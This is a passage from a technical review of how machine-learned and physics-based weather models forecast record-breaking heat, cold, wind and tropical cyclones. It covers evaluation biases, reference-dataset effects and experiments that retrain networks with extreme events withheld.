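Zhang and colleagues set a separate record for each calendar month at every land grid point outside Antarctica. The record was the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the models. They counted any value beyond that record at 00:00 or 12:00 UTC in a test year as a record-breaking event. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce hundreds of these because it covers many grid points for several days. Heat records still made up only about one in 1,100 of that year's land values, so they hardly affect an average score.

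The researchers scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, as is customary. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The ranking was the same in 2018. It also stayed the same when the researchers used the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and when they counted only the largest exceedance per month at each grid point.

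Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser 1.5° grid and reported the sizes of the errors. Two days ahead, with each model scored against its usual reference, HRES had an RMSE of about 0.9 °C on heat records, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 °C for the learned models. On wind records, HRES had an RMSE of 1.2 m/s and the learned models 1.5 to 1.6 m/s.

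The learned models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record. For cold records, HRES's error barely changed with the margin, and HRES only mildly underestimated the larger heat and wind records. The learned models also forecast fewer records than occurred. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the forecasts behave as if they were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas the equations of a physics-based model impose no such cap. They called this "a structural extrapolation problem". *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Fischer describing the analysis as a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

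### Selecting events by their outcome

A shortfall that grows with the margin would appear even if the learned models had no cap. Suppose that the most anyone can know two days ahead is that the temperature will be 38 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, 38 °C, and over all such days it is right on average. An evaluator who keeps only the hottest outcomes gets a different impression:

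| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The forecast stayed the same, but at each step the evaluator discarded more of the cooler days that balanced the hot ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, the average error of an ideal conditional-mean forecast becomes more negative or stays the same as the threshold rises. The near-linear growth that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not evidence of a cap.

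Selecting cases this way also creates the forecaster's dilemma, already seen in the Norwegian wind results, because a score restricted to actual extremes never penalizes false alarms. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also measured the trade-off between missed records and false alarms. They shifted every forecast up or down by varying amounts and calculated the share of forecast records that happened and the share of actual records that the model had forecast. HRES did better than GraphCast at every lead time. HRES also did better when they scored only the cases in which both it and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, a selection that does not depend on the outcome.

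Selection by outcome doesn't explain HRES's advantage either. Suppose a perfect physics-based model's single run is a random draw from the same distribution, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Its forecasts would still average 38 °C on the days above 40 °C, because the draw is independent of the outcome. Its RMSE on those days would be 3.8 °C, worse than the constant forecast's 3.2 °C. So sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast better than a smooth one on records. HRES must have gained its advantage in some other way, perhaps by forecasting extremes too often, being scored against a reference that suited it, or having better information about those days. Its advantage was also largest at the shortest lead times, which counts against smoothing as the main cause because smoothing increases with lead time.

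### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested the first of these possibilities in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on the records of 2022, scoring all four against the HRES analysis and pooling lead times from one to ten days. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not occur, and "ratio" is the number of records forecast divided by the number that occurred.

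| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Heat: ratio | Wind: missed | Wind: false | Wind: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, and a score computed only on records that occurred does not penalize the excess. For wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records and caught 38% of those that occurred, while the learned models caught 4 to 10%. Taken at face value, HRES forecasts would give many more correct warnings of record wind than the learned models, with a false-alarm rate no higher than GraphCast's.

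The ranking then depended on the score. When Biegert and colleagues counted only actual records, HRES was generally best, as in Zhang's first study. They also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers every day but ignores differences below the record. On this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. This score is itself biased towards cautious models. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs adds 1 to the error, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs adds 3.

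In their third approach, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated every model with the same statistical method, as Gneiting and colleagues do for average scores, then scored only the part of each forecast beyond the record. HRES no longer led consistently. Aurora was best on heat records at ten days, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long range, and the wind results converged as lead time grew. They conclude that the four models' forecasts contain roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contain somewhat less, and differ mainly in how strongly they express it. Like the original method, this approach measures only potential skill.

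### Two learned ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues go further and argue that any comparison of GraphCast or similar models with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality, because the learned models estimate the conditional mean while HRES produces one possible course of the weather. Most weather services issue probabilities, and learned ensembles now produce them, as ENS does. Leonardo Olivetti, a forecasting researcher at Uppsala University, made a related point when he told Tandon that the models in the April study were an "older generation".

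Wessel and colleagues tested operational versions of GenCast and FGN over land in 2022, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead on a 0.25° grid. They started the forecasts from ECMWF's operational analyses and scored them against the HRES analysis. A heat record was a temperature above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for that grid point, month and hour of the day, so unusually warm nights counted too. They fixed the threshold in advance and included every day in the main scores. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the days when extremes occurred rewards models that predict extremes too often.

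They also included a corrected, or post-processed, version of ENS. For each grid point and lead time the correction replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b · (ensemble mean) + seasonal term
variance = γ + δ · (ensemble variance)

Wessel and colleagues estimated the coefficients from forecasts made in 2018 and 2019.

The main measure for forecasts of whether a record would be broken was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it is not. Brier skill is the percentage by which a model's average score improves on that of ENS.

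| Record heat, 2022 | ENS | Corrected ENS | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill at 72 hours | 0 (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records that occurred ÷ records forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

The learned ensembles' advantage held at every lead time and on a score that also accounts for how far the temperature exceeds the record. It was largest over Asia. GenCast's advantage on records was only 1 to 2% in Australia and the southern extratropics, while FGN's was 9 to 12%.

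ENS missed the record heat of 19 July 2022. In London, the noon temperature was above the forecasts of all 50 ENS members, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while GenCast and FGN still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. All the models had issued similar forecasts four and a half days ahead, but the ENS members then converged on values that were too low.

Correcting ENS with a formula that has only a handful of coefficients removed most of its complete misses, so its main faults near the ground were a bias and too narrow a spread. At short lead times, the uncorrected spread was only 65 to 70% as large as it should have been. The miss rate covers only events that were actual records, so an ensemble can lower it by forecasting too many records. The corrected ENS forecast about 40% more records than occurred. The learned ensembles matched its low miss rate while forecasting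 nearly the right number of records, and their better Brier scores reflect this.

Wessel and colleagues also found that when a record fell, HRES had forecast a higher temperature than the ENS average in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, but that alone would put HRES above the mean only about half the time, as in the random draw above. A more likely contributor is that HRES used the same model and 9 km grid as the analysis that defined the outcome, while ENS ran on a coarser grid in 2022.

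### Records that exist in only one dataset

All these results depend on which analysis is treated as the truth. In 2022 Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, using the same thresholds. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES records.

Some of the mismatches occur because the same heatwave sets a record a few grid points or a day apart in the two systems. Others reflect lasting differences between them. ERA5's coarser grid smooths mountains and coastlines, and the HRES analysis is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer over parts of the Arctic. Because the thresholds come from ERA5, any such offset makes records easier or harder to break. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same effect in the 2022 heatwaves of India and Pakistan and of the Yangtze basin, which are clear in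 ERA5 but weak in the HRES analysis.

They repeated the 2020 comparison and changed only the dataset used to measure the errors, which isolates its effect on the rankings. The forecasts and the records, picked from ERA5, stayed the same. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts two days ahead, in °C for temperature and m/s for wind.

| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
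|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold records, the learned models have smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES has smaller errors against its own analysis, so each does better against the reference that shares its origin. Against its own analysis, HRES's error on heat records (0.87 °C) is even smaller than its error on all days (0.96 °C), probably because many of the ERA5 records were unremarkable in the HRES analysis. For wind records, HRES has smaller errors against both references, including when the records are taken from the HRES analysis instead of ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated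 the comparison on cases where both HRES and a learned model forecast a record. The ranking on heat again depended on the reference, but on wind the learned models had smaller errors against ERA5. HRES's advantage on wind therefore holds for records that occurred, but not for every way of choosing cases.

The learned ensembles' scores also depend on the analysis used as truth. When scored against ERA5, the operational GenCast and FGN lost most of their lead over ENS on record heat. They still had better Brier scores than ENS at 12:00 UTC, when it is daytime over most land, but worse ones at 00:00. Most of the deficit came from records that exist only in the HRES analysis. The models gave these records high probabilities, which count as false alarms against ERA5. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ENS when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models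 against the HRES analysis.

Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. The learned ensembles performed best again. FGN's Brier skill for records was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16%. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the records are not defined by either gridded analysis. It is not completely independent, since both analyses use reports from these stations. The forecasts also came from the nearest grid point, which may be a poor match for a station in a valley. That may help explain why 50 to 52% of station records lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ENS.

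### Deeper records, and cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues tested one variable in one year. They also used ENS as it ran in 2022, before ECMWF increased its resolution, so the present ENS might do better. Van Velthoven and colleagues studied the same year, but added cold and wind and asked what happens far beyond the old record. They compared ENS with FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast called GenCast-mini, and U-Cast, a learned ensemble built on a standard image-processing network. They measured the depth of a record as

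depth = (value − old record) / s

where s is the typical year-to-year variation of that month's extreme at that place. For cold the sign is reversed. They took old records from 1979 to 2021, so none of the models had trained on later years.

Their main score is a threshold-weighted CRPS. The evaluator raises any ensemble member or outcome below the record to the record value, then computes the CRPS as usual. Suppose the record is 40 °C and half the members forecast 39 °C and half 42 °C. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.5, a penalty for the false alarm. If it reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.5. An ensemble entirely below 40 °C would score 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

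All four learned ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days when scored against ERA5. For heat two days ahead, the improvement was 18 to 34% at the record itself and 55 to 62% at a depth of 2. These results do not prove that the models extrapolate well, because only 28 heat cases reached that depth, many probably from the same few events, and ENS had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, FGN was 18% worse than ENS by ordinary CRPS. Even at the record itself, about 99% of FGN's improvement came from days on which no record was set. Avoiding false alarms is valuable to forecasters, but it is a different skill from predicting how hot a record day will be. Some of the false alarms also occur because the thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of ENS.

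The cold results are better evidence. At a depth of 2, all four learned ensembles beat ENS on the 203 cases that actually occurred. FGN's average score on those cases was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for ENS.

The models differed on wind. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and FGN improved on ENS by 16 to 19% at the record boundary, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse than ENS. At ten days and a depth of 2, U-Cast and FGN had fallen slightly behind ENS, but ArchesWeatherGen remained ahead at every depth and lead time. GenCast-mini uses a coarse grid and a reduced network, so its result is weak evidence about the full GenCast.

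### The wider record by type of extreme

Records are the far end of a larger literature on extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* sorts the evidence on extremes that are rare but within the range of the training data:

| Type of extreme | Learned models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land points at longer range |
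| Wind | Scores at individual grid points in some regions | Peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | High-resolution models, location of the heaviest rain | The most extreme amounts in single forecasts |
| Atmospheric rivers | Amount of moisture transport, location | Detection, size and strength |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |
| Two weeks ahead and beyond | Longer lead times | Shorter lead times, cold waves, atypical events |

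Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts. Learned models forecast the moisture at each point accurately, but algorithms that trace the outlines of atmospheric rivers find the forecast ones too small, too weak and too smooth. Researchers designed many of those algorithms for physics-based output, which may bias the comparison. Generally, learned models locate weather systems well, while physics-based models forecast their peak intensity more accurately. Google DeepMind's cyclone model shows that training on measured intensities can improve a learned model's forecasts of the peak.

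In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models timed the front better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce its sharp edge. Schumacher and colleagues (2025) suggest that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, they timed this front well because it moved at a typical speed, and they could mistime one that does not.

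The review favors physics-based models for forecasting record-breaking events, although only a handful of its 73 studies cover them. Its evidence comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues and a few individual events. The best known is the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, which broke local temperature records by up to 5 °C. Pasche and colleagues (2025) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but worse over the whole region and period. HRES had smaller errors at short lead times, which is unusual for summer weather, and Pasche and colleagues interpret this as poor extrapolation by the neural models. But HRES was worse at forecasting the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

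The short-range result deserves some weight because selecting an event for its outcome causes only a small bias when little is uncertain. A large shortfall a day or two ahead is therefore harder to attribute to selection. Still, the result comes from one event and deterministic models. In a later case, the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probabilities than ENS, although both ensemble means were too low in the northeast. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out the October preprints by Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues. Physics World reports that the April study's team is now testing probabilistic models in the same way.

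### What a local record tests

Zhang and colleagues treat a value outside the local range of the training data as a test of extrapolation. They chose this criterion over a looser geometric one, which counts any weather state outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training examples. Because each state contains millions of numbers, almost every new day lies outside the hull, so the geometric criterion barely distinguishes a heatwave from ordinary weather.

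The local definition has weaknesses too. A temperature that breaks the June record in Siberia is common in Spain, so a local record, like the Dubai storm, may resemble training examples from other regions. An unprecedented atmospheric pattern, meanwhile, may not break a temperature record anywhere. Some "records" in these studies also fall within the local training data. Zhang's and Wessel's records cover years only up to 2017, but the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, and the version of FGN that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Only Van Velthoven's thresholds for 2022 cover every model's training years.

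With these limits, the April study shows that forecasts from one generation of deterministic models, taken at face value, give too little warning of records. The evidence is strongest for wind, since HRES had smaller errors on actual wind records under both references. Even for wind, the cause may be smoothing of small, intense maxima rather than a failure to extrapolate. ArchesWeatherGen's results also suggest that an ensemble can avoid much of the problem.

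In the October studies, learned ensembles gave better probabilities than ENS for most of the records of 2022, and Wessel and colleagues support this for heat with station data. They say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. A learned model can also fall short on the most extreme days and still beat ENS if ENS is too narrow or biased. Records broken by the widest margins would test extrapolation most severely, but they are the rarest, and no choice of score can make up for the small number of cases. Researchers who study records as they occur also cannot control how many similar events were in the training data, which determines whether a forecast was an extrapolation.

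## Retraining with the strongest events left out

Researchers remove a class of events from the training data, train a new copy of the network from scratch, and test it on the removed events. The control is a copy trained on all the data. Both copies forecast the same events from the same starting states and are scored against the same reference, so errors in ERA5 and the bias from choosing cases by their outcome affect both. The gap between their scores therefore comes from the missing examples.

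### A chaotic system with a region missing

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, tried this on a toy model of the atmosphere. The Lorenz-63 system has three variables, and their rates of change are

x′ = 10 · (y − x)
y′ = x · (28 − z) − y
z′ = x · y − (8/3) · z

The solution traces the shape of a butterfly when plotted in three dimensions, circling one wing and crossing to the other at irregular intervals. The same equations hold in both wings, so a network that had learned them from one wing would also predict correctly in the other.

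Scher and Messori trained a small network to predict the three values a short step ahead. With training data from the whole butterfly, its error was typically below 0.03 in rescaled units, and a million-step rollout reproduced the full shape. With data from only one wing, its error in the missing wing rose to about 0.7, which made the forecasts there useless. They pointed back towards the wing it was trained on, and a rollout started in the missing wing reached that wing within a few steps.

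A smaller gap in the training data did less damage. When only the tip of one wing was left out, errors there were about ten times as large as elsewhere, but the forecasts were still reasonable and long rollouts entered the missing region. Scher and Messori also found that holding certain neurons constant spoiled the forecasts in one wing but barely changed them in the other. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules for separate regions instead of one rule for the whole system.

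In their second toy model, Lorenz-95, the networks instead forecast withheld states as accurately as the rest. The model has 40 points arranged in a circle, and the networks apply the same calculation at every point, so a pattern is equivalent to the same pattern shifted along the circle. To keep shifted copies out of the training data, Scher and Messori had to choose which states to withhold without regard to position. The networks may have succeeded because a state that is new as a whole can still consist of familiar pieces, but Scher and Messori call the result somewhat counter-intuitive and note that a missing region is hard to define in 40 dimensions.

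### FourCastNet without major cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the experiment on a real weather model, FourCastNet. They chose it because it was publicly available for training and took much less computing to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

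Each training example is a snapshot of the whole globe, so the researchers could not remove a storm and keep the rest of that day's weather. They removed every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N, along with the snapshots just before it. In ERA5, that pressure roughly marks a Category 3 cyclone, and stronger storms have lower central pressure. This removed a quarter of the data. To test the effect of having less data, they made another dataset by deleting a random quarter that contained no major storms. Two more datasets each left out the major storms of only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, starting from different random weights.

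The test set was 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. These count as Category 5 storms in the study, but ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, so the set leaves out some storms that reached Category 5 in reality. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
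|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms intensified, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, without major cyclones | About the same |
| Major cyclones everywhere | Intensification stalled at about 980 hPa |
| Major cyclones in the western Pacific | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Major cyclones in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

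Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours in 2023, illustrates the failure. The networks trained on all the data, or on a random three-quarters of it, forecast the strengthening about a day late, but nearly all of their 255 forecasts took the pressure below 970 hPa. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the ERA5 value as 960 hPa in an article for *SIAM News*. The networks trained without major cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first. None of their forecasts fell below 980 hPa in five days, and nothing in them would have shown a forecaster that they were wrong.

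The pattern held across all 20 storms. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without major cyclones followed the storm for about a day, and then their forecast intensification slowed sharply. When a forecast began a day after the crossing, they predicted a weakening storm, much as the Lorenz-63 forecasts drifted back to the familiar wing. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the rollout had become unstable and was about to break down.

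The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary weather, with similar RMSE and anomaly correlation both globally and in the tropics. They also forecast Category 1 and 2 storms and the tracks of the strongest storms about equally well. A developer who checked only average scores would have had no reason to prefer one version.

### Low pressure without the right winds

The training data without major cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because mid-latitude winter storms often reach them. The networks did not generalize from these storms to the tropics. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its low pressure often coincides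 with light winds. The combination of low pressure with the winds and moisture of a cyclone was therefore new to the networks.

The researchers also tested whether the forecast winds matched the forecast pressures. Above the lowest kilometre or so, the wind V around a cyclone at a distance r from its centre should approximately satisfy

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + f · V

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, g is gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis forces that oppose it. Storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on all the data violated it, and so did forecasts from those trained without major cyclones. The difference between the two was within the uncertainty. Since the networks trained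 on all the data deepened the storms fairly well anyway, the missing balance does not explain why the others failed, and enforcing it might not help them. The study reports these wind profiles but no separate score for peak wind, so its evidence on intensity comes from pressure.

### Transfer between ocean basins

Networks trained without one basin's major cyclones predicted that every Category 5 storm in that basin would intensify, which networks trained without any major cyclones could not do. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, their forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on all the data. The networks therefore learned at least part of the pattern of intensification independently of location, even though they could have learned from the latitude, longitude and terrain implicit in the inputs that only certain oceans have violent storms.

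The transfer was incomplete, and the researchers suggest this is because those networks had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the excluded cases, but less so for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. The networks trained without Atlantic storms kept roughly nine-tenths of the strong examples and still did worse there. Some of what the network learned must be tied to the basin, though at most seven test storms lie outside the western Pacific.

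Networks have also transferred between regions in a simpler task. *From Regional to Global* (2026) describes networks that calculate which areas of the surface influenced the air reaching a measuring site. Networks trained on three regions gave reasonable results in a fourth. However, that test concerns typical conditions, and a network needs much less from its training data to get those right than to get extremes right.

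### Did transfer explain the Dubai forecast?

Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's forecast of the 2024 Dubai storm to what the model learned from similar storms in other regions. They averaged the rain over a box 100 km wide around the city. In ERA5, rain in this box peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, and the largest value for the box in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. Since the one-day forecast exceeded 33 mm, FuXi's five-day failure mostly reflects smoothing, not an inability to forecast more rain than it had seen in the region.

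The wind and the humidity near Dubai were each within their local range, but their product, the northward transport of moisture, was outside its range. Sun and colleagues then searched the training data for storms of the same type between 20°N and 50°N, leaving out any within 500 km of a tropical cyclone. They found many with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

Their other evidence for transfer is GraphCast's receptive field, the part of the input that influences a given output. They traced the rainfall forecast for Dubai back through the network and found that, although nearby inputs matter most, a single six-hour step also responds to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This is weak support for transfer because it shows which parts of the current weather affect the forecast for Dubai, not which past storms shaped the network's parameters.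 GraphCast uses the same small networks at every node of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida changes the calculation for Arabia even if no information passes between the two. A network with a much smaller receptive field could transfer patterns in the same way.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a decisive test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions, but they considered this too expensive. Other results suggest that having similar storms in the training data is not enough for accurate forecasts. For the five heaviest rainstorms of this type in 2020 to 2023, with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data contained heavier ones. Selecting the five heaviest storms guarantees some shortfall, but GraphCast also forecast heavy rain too rarely across all its forecasts for April 2024,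 which were not selected this way. The 60 mm at Dubai was near the top of what GraphCast usually forecasts at that lead time, which may be one reason it did so well there. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so the storm may have been unusually predictable.

ECMWF reports a similar case in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In January 2025 a snowstorm broke records along the US Gulf Coast. AIFS forecast it ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, and ECMWF says the event has no clear analogue in ERA5 or its own analyses. But heavy snow is common farther north, and nobody can tell how much the network relied on those examples without retraining it with them left out.

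### How far the cyclone result reaches

In the 2024 preprint of *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues wrote that learned models "will fail" on extremes with no precedent anywhere. In the published version, they changed this to "might fail" and described the implications for other models and other extremes as speculative. They still expect the result to carry over, because most learned models are trained in much the same way.

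One theoretical argument partly supports them. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives how far a large enough network's predictions fall short beyond the training maximum, and finds that the shortfall depends on the training score and the data, not on the architecture. If so, a newer network trained on squared error would share FourCastNet's weakness, while one trained on a different score might not. As confirmation, the paper cites errors on record-breaking events that grow with the margin by which the record is broken, but selecting events by their outcome also produces this pattern.

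The experiment also tests a large jump, from training on Category 1 and 2 storms to forecasting Category 5. An operational model has trained on Category 5 storms, so its hardest case would be a storm slightly stronger than any before. That is closer to withholding the tip of a Lorenz wing than the whole wing, and the cyclone study has no intermediate steps to show how quickly forecasts deteriorate as the gap widens. Heatwaves may also differ from cyclones, because a stronger heatwave involves many of the same processes as a weaker one and a network may therefore learn more from mild examples. Testing this would need a separate withholding experiment.

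A regional model gave a more encouraging result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model called StormGen on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first hours of each withheld storm. For a typical one, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, the model generated versions lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record.

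Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather that a storm would become extreme, which is the harder part of a forecast. StormGen's result shows that a generative model can produce rainfall beyond its training examples on request, which is useful for testing flood defences, but it does not show that the model would issue the right warning.

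Such experiments are rare because they require so much computing. One FourCastNet training run took about a week on four A100 chips, so the 25 networks needed roughly 700 chip-days. Training GraphCast 25 times would take more than 22,000 chip-days. FourCastNet is a 2022 model that uses only 20 variables and makes single forecasts, so the experiment does not cover ensembles such as GenCast and FGN. Those ensembles could give a small probability to a storm stronger than any in their training data, even if their average forecast were too weak. The experiment is also limited because cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, and neither the training data nor the test data contains a realistic eyewall.

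### Ensembles of thousands of forecasts

Estimating very rare events, like issuing warnings, requires learned models to extrapolate. A fast model can simulate thousands of alternative summers, and planners would like to use them to estimate how hot a once-in-a-thousand-years day might be. If the network cannot go beyond its training examples, a longer simulation adds no information about the rarest events. The cyclone study raises this concern about climate emulators. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses large ensembles from the emulator ACE2 to estimate the probability of extreme rain and heat, and warns that an emulator may not generalise to conditions missing from its training period.

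Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, asked how much hotter that summer could have been. For every day from June to August, they made 7,424 forecasts with SFNO, an NVIDIA network design, using 29 separately trained networks and many slightly altered starting states. They compared the temperatures forecast ten days ahead with ERA5 and with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble.

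The large learned ensemble produced hotter temperatures than both. The observed temperature lay outside the range of the physics-based ensemble in 5.8% of cases and outside that of the learned one in 0.6%. To allow for the difference in size, Risser and colleagues also fitted a statistical distribution for extremes to the 50 physics-based members and extrapolated it to the hottest one-in-a-thousand temperature. The learned ensemble's value was still clearly higher over 30.6% of land, including much of Greenland, Alaska and northern Russia, usually by 1 to 3 °C. Over about 41% of land, the physics-based extrapolation was almost certainly higher.

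These results call for caution, partly because a larger ensemble will always miss fewer events. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 7,424 members, the outcome would fall outside the range in only about 0.03% of cases, so a miss rate of 0.6% means the ensemble still gives too little probability to some outcomes. The two systems also have different averages. When Risser and colleagues compared ensembles of similar size, the distributions were statistically indistinguishable over only 22% of land, but over 97% after they subtracted each model's average. Where the learned ensemble is hotter, much of the extra heat may therefore come from the model running warm there rather than from a better sample of rare weather. Extrapolating from 58 of the learned members gave values only about 0.25 °C below the full learned ensemble on average, which suggests that size alone explains little of the 1 to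 3 °C difference.

Risser and colleagues give several reasons to trust the ensemble. Its forecast skill matches that of the physics-based one, its spread is about as large as its error, and measurements from Greenland show that the high temperatures it generates there are realistic. However, its networks receive no information about soil moisture, and dry soil can intensify a heatwave. The researchers also say they did not test whether the networks can generate events more extreme than those in their training climate.

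### Checking extremes that nobody has observed

No measurements exist for events that have not happened, so researchers can test a network against a long physics-based simulation instead. They train the network on a short stretch of the simulation and compare the extremes it generates with those in the rest. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, used 1,000 years from a climate model to check the heat extremes that their generative network produced beyond its training sample, and found them statistically plausible. This test covers far more rare events than any observed record, but it inherits the climate model's errors. Matching statistics also do not guarantee that each generated heatwave could develop in the real atmosphere.

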